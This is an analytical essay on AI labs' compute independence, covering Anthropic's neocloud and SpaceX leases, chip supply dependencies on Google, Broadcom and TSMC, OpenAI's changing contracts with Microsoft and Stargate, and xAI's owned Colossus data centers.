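Anthropic's payments are a tiny part of Amazon's total sales, although Amazon's Anthropic shares and notes are worth far more to it. Nscale, a neocloud, depends on Anthropic for its future. It can't credibly threaten to leave, so Anthropic should get better treatment from Nscale than from Amazon in disputes over price or delivery. This leverage is probably the most real gain in independence that a lab gets by moving away from hyperscalers, and the lab gets it whether it rents from a neocloud or has its own site.

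A partner this small may not be able to deliver. Nscale has promised only "best efforts" to finance its Anthropic project. Another neocloud, Lambda, would lose $34.9 billion of a contract if it failed to secure a lease on the building. In its November filing, Anthropic warned that if such partners can no longer get financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers, and predicted that many neoclouds would fail or merge. Musk is not a neutral forecaster, because he runs SpaceX, which competes with neoclouds to rent out computing. But Anthropic would still have a problem if even a few of its partners failed. A hyperscaler that builds with its own profits is much less likely to run out of money halfway through building a campus.

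### Twenty years of power, five years of chips

Some of Anthropic's power and data center contracts last 20 years, with payments that rise annually. They include take-or-pay terms, which require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. At sites with their own gas generators, Anthropic also pays for the fuel, with no cap on the cost. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center company's power contract.

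The open-ended fuel bill is less of a risk than it sounds. A gas plant that supplies 1 gigawatt all year burns roughly 70 million MMBtu, the unit traders use to price gas. If the price doubled from $4 to $8 per MMBtu, Anthropic would pay about $280 million more a year. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts recent rental deals for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems at about $16 million per megawatt a year, or $16 billion for a gigawatt. The extra fuel cost would be less than 2% of that.

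The same research estimates that leasing a building with power but no computers costs about $2 million per megawatt a year. That is roughly an eighth of the price of rented computing, so a lab that leases such a building directly cuts the host out of that share. Most of the rest goes to chips and the profits of the companies that supply, finance and run them.

A lab with a 20-year power contract and five-year chip leases has to get new chips three times before the power contract ends. Each time, a chip supplier can ask for more if it knows that the lab already owes rent on a building that earns nothing without chips. At 22V Research's price, that rent is about $167 million for every month a finished 1-gigawatt building sits without chips, not counting lost sales.

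Anthropic reduces its dependence on any single kind of chip by designing for several. Global Data Center Hub argues that a building leased today can use whichever of these chips are available when it is finished. Switching chips would probably still require changes to the cooling and cabling, so it gets harder as the opening date approaches.

### What every arrangement shares

Google designs the TPU's architecture, and Broadcom turns the design into a layout that a factory can produce and supplies parts such as the fast connections between chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, then makes the chip, according to Trendflows' *Anthropic's $30B Run-Rate and the 3.5 GW TPU Pact*. Google and Broadcom have extended their partnership to at least 2031, DataCenterNews reports.

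TSMC also makes the main processors for Nvidia, AMD and Amazon. All these accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked next to the processor, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A lab that switches from Amazon's cloud to its own site, and from Trainium to TPUs, can still depend on the same four companies.

| Supplier | Own site with TPUs | Own site with Nvidia chips | Amazon's cloud with Trainium |
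|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Google and Broadcom | Nvidia | Amazon |
| Chip manufacturer | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Construction and electrical equipment | Contractors and a few large manufacturers | Contractors and a few large manufacturers | Contractors and a few large manufacturers |
| Electricity | Utility or on-site gas | Utility or on-site gas | Utility or on-site gas |
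| Money | Outside lenders, often with a supplier's backstop | Outside lenders, often with a supplier's backstop | Mostly Amazon |

A war or earthquake that stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan would cut off new accelerators for every lab and every cloud provider. Machines already running would keep running, whoever owned them. During a milder shortage, the biggest buyers would probably do best because they order years ahead and in large quantities. Anthropic benefits from Google's and Broadcom's position as TSMC customers when it uses TPUs. If it designed its own chip to avoid depending on them, it would have to compete for TSMC's capacity as a much smaller customer.

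Builders and utilities are more local. A lab can spread its sites over several states so that no single grid operator can hold up all of them. But it still competes with the hyperscalers for electricians, transformers and gas turbines, and it or its developer has to secure them directly, while a cloud customer can leave that to a provider such as Amazon.

### A lab that leaves Google and needs it more

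A hypothetical lab gets 40% of its computing from Google (on TPUs), 35% from Amazon (on Trainium) and 25% from Microsoft (on Nvidia chips). It moves half of the computing it gets from each provider to its own sites. The right-hand columns show what happens if it fills those sites entirely with TPUs, or half with TPUs and half with Nvidia chips.

| Share of the lab's computing | Before | Own sites all TPUs | Own sites half TPUs, half Nvidia |
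|---|---|---|---|
| In Google's buildings | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| In Amazon's buildings | 35% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| In Microsoft's buildings | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| On own sites | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| On TPUs | 40% | 70% | 45% |
| On Trainium | 35% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| On Nvidia chips | 25% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

If the lab uses only TPUs at its own sites, the share of its compute that Google hosts falls from 40% to 20%, but the share that runs on Google-designed chips rises from 40% to 70%. If Google then shut the lab out of Google's data centers, the damage would be half as large as before.

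If Google stopped supplying chips, the lab would be hurt much more after the move than before it. Suppose the lab plans to double its computing next year in the same proportions, and no new TPUs arrive. Before the move, it would have reached 160% of its current computing instead of 200%. After the move, it would reach only 130%. The lab is now less exposed to being shut out but more exposed to a chip shortfall, which is the likelier threat because a chip designer can fall behind on deliveries and blame the factory, whereas shutting a customer out would mean openly breaking a contract.

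Google has less leverage over the lab than one might expect from the 70% figure, because Google also wants to sell TPUs and Broadcom has its own contracts to honor. The TPUs already installed would keep working, so the lab is much safer from a sudden shutdown than it would be if Google hosted 70% of its machines.

The lab also depends on whoever operates the sites it owns. If one neocloud runs all of them, it hosts half of the lab's computing, more than Google did at the start.

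Anthropic may be heading toward something like the arrangement in the middle column. In April 2026, it announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 (Anthropic 2026). Investment analysts at 22V Research forecast that Broadcom's custom chips, mainly TPUs, will make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade, and that Nvidia's share will peak in 2027. Anthropic could still change its mind about chips it hasn't ordered.

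### Software that runs on several kinds of chip

Anthropic protects itself against depending on one chip designer mainly by running its models on more than one design. Its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* describes using TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, and the company has since added AMD's GPUs.

The same model weights can be used on any of these chips, but each type of chip needs its own programs to multiply them because it arranges memory, divides up work and passes results to neighboring chips differently. Engineers have to write the most heavily used operations separately for each type, or adapt a compiler to do it, and then tune them until the chip spends little time waiting. They also have to check that the results match, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways.

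Making its software run well on several companies' chips gives a lab bargaining power. If Google raises the price of TPUs by 30%, a lab that can run only on TPUs has to pay, but one whose software already runs well on Nvidia and AMD chips can ask for other offers. Because Google knows this, the lab can use the threat of switching to negotiate even if it never switches.

The ability to move jobs between machines is much less useful in an emergency, because a lab can move jobs only to machines that exist and have room. If the hypothetical lab lost the use of its TPUs when they were 70% of its computing, and a tenth of its other machines were idle, it could recover only 3 of the 70 percentage points. It would have to drop the rest of the work or take machines away from research.

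Training is harder to move than serving customers, because labs normally use one kind of chip for a whole training run. A lab could restart from a saved checkpoint on another kind, but it would need software already tested on those chips and a second cluster of similar size. Customers' requests are easier to divide up, because each one needs only a small group of machines.

To keep this flexibility, a lab has to retune its software for every new generation of each chip, and work on AMD's chips takes engineers away from TPUs. A lab that runs 70% of its work on TPUs will be tempted to let its software for other chips fall behind, which would make its threat to leave less believable just as it came to need that threat more.

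Not every chip is available for every building, either. Amazon mostly keeps Trainium in its own data centers. AMD could be another option elsewhere, but its deal with Anthropic depends on agreement on price and financing, among other conditions. For a lab's own site, the realistic bidders are Nvidia, AMD, and Google with Broadcom. The lab can use their competing offers to negotiate only until it signs, after which it owes five years of rent on one company's chips.

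## Have OpenAI and xAI become more independent by building?

Anthropic's first dedicated sites opened only in 2026, so it is too early to tell how much freedom they will give the company. OpenAI and xAI have longer histories. OpenAI relied on one cloud company, Microsoft, then signed up many other suppliers. xAI built and ran its own data centers.

### From one cloud to any cloud

OpenAI has worked with Microsoft since 2019. Until January 2025, Microsoft was the exclusive provider of its new cloud capacity, according to GeekWire. That month the companies replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new order before going elsewhere. Microsoft (2025) also announced that it had "approved OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity", mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a $500 billion data center project that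 it presented at the White House with Oracle and others.

So OpenAI had needed approval from Microsoft, its cloud partner, to build at all. The approval was of limited use for serving customers, because OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models, still had to run on Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could now buy computing from anyone. In the same agreement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to Microsoft's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025). This looks like a trade, though neither company called it one.

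The limits on selling lasted longer. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. Microsoft and OpenAI then noted in a joint statement that Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" API calls, in which the model remembers nothing between requests. Any such calls that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon would also run on Azure. OpenAI also had to share revenue with Microsoft from its partnerships with other clouds. Owning data centers would not have freed OpenAI from either term.

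The rule about API calls ended on April 27, 2026, but OpenAI still has to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue. These are the latest terms that Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) have announced.

| Date | Where OpenAI may buy computing | Where OpenAI may sell its models | What Microsoft kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | New capacity only from Microsoft | API only on Azure | Exclusivity |
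| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declines | API only on Azure | First refusal and a large new Azure order |
| October 2025 | Anywhere | API on Azure, most other products anywhere | $250 billion more in Azure orders and a stake of about 27% |
| April 2026 | Anywhere | Any cloud, but Azure first | A share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and a license until 2032 |

The companies emphasize different parts of this deal. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote that its products "will now be available across all clouds", according to W.Media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms*. Microsoft first lists its position as OpenAI's primary cloud partner. OpenAI's products must launch first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support them. Read literally, this condition lets OpenAI launch elsewhere first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling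 to support the products.

In January 2025, Microsoft said its exclusive rights to OpenAI's API would continue through 2030, but they ended 15 months later. This is encouraging for labs that want to change a bad contract, though they should expect their partners to try to renegotiate terms that favor the lab too.

### What OpenAI still buys from Microsoft

Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 30, 2026, according to Prior (2026) in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That averages about $6 billion a quarter. Microsoft took in $10 billion in the next quarter, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. The annual figure includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments as well as its payments for computing, and the quarterly figure probably does too. Still, OpenAI pays Microsoft far more than it did before it was free to leave.

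OpenAI might nevertheless depend less on Microsoft if its spending elsewhere has grown even faster. In 2025, about half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors. No comparable figure for 2026 is public. The $250 billion commitment will keep OpenAI's payments to Microsoft high in any case. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would need more than six years to meet it, even if every dollar counted toward it.

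Microsoft would also suffer if OpenAI left, because about 11% of its revenue now comes from OpenAI. Anthropic's yearly commitment to Amazon equals only 1.5% of Amazon's revenue.

Microsoft has also kept a license to OpenAI's technology. Under the October 2025 terms, its rights explicitly covered model weights and OpenAI's intellectual property in data center hardware and software. The April summary mentions only "models and products". A legal right to the weights doesn't mean Microsoft has a copy, but it uses OpenAI's models in its own products, so it presumably holds copies that security at OpenAI's own data centers wouldn't protect.

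### Who controls Stargate?

Other companies hold most of the layers at the Stargate sites. In New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Epoch AI expects the site to have the computing power of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028. OpenAI's position there is similar to Anthropic's at Project Rainier. The developer Crusoe built the best-known Stargate data center, according to The Business Index's *Crusoe Built OpenAI's Biggest Data Center Now It's Betting on Tiny Ones* (2026).

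OpenAI has more say in Ohio, where it leases the campus directly, but SB Energy will own and operate the site and build a $33 billion power plant for it. Nvidia is backstopping the first 4.25 gigawatts. Deutscher relays a news report that Nvidia would also cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gave up the lease and nobody else took it. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would pay up to $105 billion of the shortfall. That is eight times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so SB Energy had good reason to want a guarantee from another company.

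The Ohio campus makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft but more dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia will supply the chips and guarantee the lease, and it is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the campus as "long-lived infrastructure for Nvidia compute". If OpenAI wanted to fill a hall with AMD's chips in 2033, it would probably have to negotiate with Nvidia.

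Stargate has not gone smoothly. In July 2026, 18 months after the White House announcement, the Russian outlet ServerNews (2026) relayed an industry analysis that the project faced serious risks and that it was still unproven whether it could become more than a plan. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* reports that OpenAI's data center chief left as the company moved from Stargate toward leasing capacity from clouds. In October, OpenAI put Uday Ruddarraju, who had run infrastructure at xAI, in charge of its computing and data center units, according to Constantin. His appointment and the Georgia site that OpenAI led itself may mean that the company wants to do more of its own building again.

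The dates suggest that OpenAI's freedom has come mostly from new contracts and additional suppliers. It won the right to buy anywhere in October 2025 and to sell anywhere in April 2026. It didn't announce the Ohio lease until August 2026, and the first machines there are due in 2028.

OpenAI's plans to build data centers may have helped it bargain with Microsoft, which knew that Oracle and others were ready to supply OpenAI. But OpenAI would have had much the same bargaining power if it had rented machines in Oracle's cloud, because it only needed another company with chips and electricity to sell.

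### What xAI got by owning

xAI built its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 120 days, according to StorageNewsletter. The site has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI will wait more than a year for its first 800 megawatts in Ohio, although that campus is much larger and needs a new power plant.

Besides speed, xAI gained control over how its machines were used. No cloud company could put a rival's training run ahead of Grok's, and xAI didn't need a partner's permission to put up its next building. xAI's owner could also later decide to rent out machines, which few cloud customers could do on such a scale.

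But xAI still needed Nvidia. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) concluded that Nvidia's grip on frontier computing "remains intact". Most of the GPUs in the second phase of Colossus II are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the Chinese outlet Ifeng (2026). SpaceX, xAI's parent, wants to make chips with Tesla and Intel in a project called Terafab, but that won't supply chips for the machines it has to order now.

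xAI also needed a great deal of money. Spending on AI data centers and chips reached $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Futurum's *SpaceX S-1*. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the AI business lost about $2.5 billion in one quarter. A young lab can't cover such costs for long without a rich backer. SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). Elon Musk ran both companies and may have had other reasons to merge them, but the lab that came closest to owning its data centers is now a division of SpaceX.

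SpaceX has agreed to pay about $20.2 billion to lease some of the computing equipment in its data centers from Valor, a firm run by one of SpaceX's directors, according to SpaceWar.

Electricity has caused the most public trouble. In July 2026, the Chinese outlet TMTPost (2026) reported on a lawsuit that asks a court to shut down gas turbines powering Colossus II, alleging that SpaceX runs them without the required permits. TMTPost expected the court to order a shutdown until SpaceX had the permits, perhaps after giving it time to comply. An owner has to deal with such problems itself instead of leaving them to a cloud host, and its machines stop if it loses in court.

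### How SpaceX became Anthropic's landlord

SpaceX could rent out Colossus 1 partly because the site was a poor match for its newer data centers. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting it to the others because the chips did not match and data took too long to travel between the sites. SpaceX had to find a use for the machines because it owned them, whereas a lab that rents might have asked its cloud provider for different ones or let the contract run out.

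It found one in a competitor that was short of computing. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what the two companies have disclosed about the deal:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic rents | Price | Earliest notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6 | All of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 GPUs | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| June 12 | About 325,000 GPUs at both Colossus sites | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | After three months |
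| October 26 | More capacity, with full delivery expected in December | About $3.1 billion a month, up to $120.5 billion in total | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

After the initial period, either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's", Musk wrote in May. A few days later, SpaceX's lawyers told the US securities regulator that the company did not depend on the contract, because it could easily give the machines to other customers or use them itself.

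SpaceX's other deals support this. Google is paying $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 (robonomics, *SpaceX*), and Reflection AI, another developer, is paying $150 million a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Google's price works out at about $8,400 per GPU a month, more than twice the $3,850 in Anthropic's June terms. Google may be getting newer chips, so the gap doesn't prove that Anthropic got a bargain, but it suggests that SpaceX could have found another tenant without much trouble.

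### Who pays for idle machines?

An owner pays for its machines whether or not anyone uses them. SpaceX spent $20.4 billion on AI between January 2025 and March 2026. Spread over five years, that is $340 million a month, before electricity, staff and interest. Renting to Anthropic has more than covered that amount. Parekh reports that in October SpaceX announced its first profit as a public company, driven by its AI business.

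This worked because computing was scarce. Either company could give notice, so in a glut Anthropic could leave for cheaper machines and SpaceX would be left with many idle GPUs. SpaceX could also end the deal during a shortage and rent the machines to someone else at a higher price. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, points out that SpaceX has also told investors it may take capacity back for "our own internal initiatives".

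Anthropic and SpaceX both have a lot to lose. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, compared with the roughly $1.9 billion a month it spent on all its computing in the second quarter of 2026. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. At the full rate, Anthropic's share would pass 40%, even with Google's rent added to SpaceX's revenue.

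That may be why the October terms are longer. Under the June terms, either company could have left by early November 2026. Now the first agreement can't end before about April 2027, and the second can't end before the end of May. This gives Anthropic several more months of certainty, but it still has to plan for losing the machines before its own sites can replace them. For instance, Anthropic leases a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky that is bigger than Colossus 1, but it won't start to open until late 2027, according to capefearadvisors.

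Anthropic has thus taken on another rival as a supplier. Musk's company knows how much computing Anthropic uses, and its staff run the building where copies of Claude are likely to be. Anthropic still preferred this to having less computing, since a lab short of machines has limited choice about who owns them.

### What would stop if the partner left?

A lab is independent to the extent that its most important partner could withdraw without causing it large or lasting losses. OpenAI's most important partner is still Microsoft.

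If Microsoft broke its contracts and cut OpenAI off at the start of 2027, OpenAI would lose about 1.9 gigawatts of computing. This assumes that 25% of the $10 billion OpenAI pays Microsoft each quarter is revenue share, which leaves about $30 billion a year for renting computing. It also assumes a rent of $16 billion a year per gigawatt, which is 22V Research's price for Nvidia's newest systems. Older machines rent for less, so the loss could well be higher. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio would replace less than half of that capacity, and not until 2028. Until then, OpenAI would have to fit its most important work onto machines from Oracle, CoreWeave and others, and drop the rest.

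xAI has no equivalent of Microsoft, and its most important outside supplier is Nvidia. If Nvidia stopped selling to SpaceX, Grok would keep running and training the next day. Chips would fail, of course. If 5% failed each year and SpaceX couldn't replace any, it would still have about 90% of them after two years. But it couldn't expand, and its rivals would have newer chips by then. SpaceX would fall behind slowly, while OpenAI would have to start shutting things down at once.

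| Who withdraws | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from OpenAI | Everything on Azure, perhaps 2 gigawatts | Until other clouds have room, or Ohio opens in 2028 and later |
| Nvidia, from SpaceX | Expansion, but nothing already running | Until SpaceX can get other chips, possibly years |
| A court or power supplier, from Colossus II | Any hall without other power | Until SpaceX gets permits or another supply |
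| SpaceX, from Anthropic | Up to $3.1 billion of computing a month, after 90 days | Until Anthropic finds or opens other capacity |

By this measure, xAI is more independent than OpenAI in its daily work, mainly because it owns its machines. Its weak point is electricity, since a single order could halt part of Colossus II faster than Nvidia could. SpaceX can also ease a shortage of machines for Grok by taking back those it rents to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI. OpenAI has no such reserve, but it has more suppliers and doesn't have to find tenants when its plans change.

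None of these break-ups has happened, so the comparison uses estimates, and the OpenAI estimate depends heavily on my assumption about revenue share.

The two labs also differ in many ways besides who owns their data centers. xAI had Musk's money and reputation behind it when it sought chips and loans, and most new labs have no comparable backer.

OpenAI renegotiated with Microsoft while it was also planning Stargate and signing up other suppliers, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. SpaceX absorbed xAI before anyone could see whether a lab on its own could keep paying for data centers like xAI's. Both histories come from years when computing was scarce, when SpaceX could fill a site it didn't need and lenders were eager to fund new ones. A year or two of falling demand would be a much harder test, especially for whoever owns the data centers.
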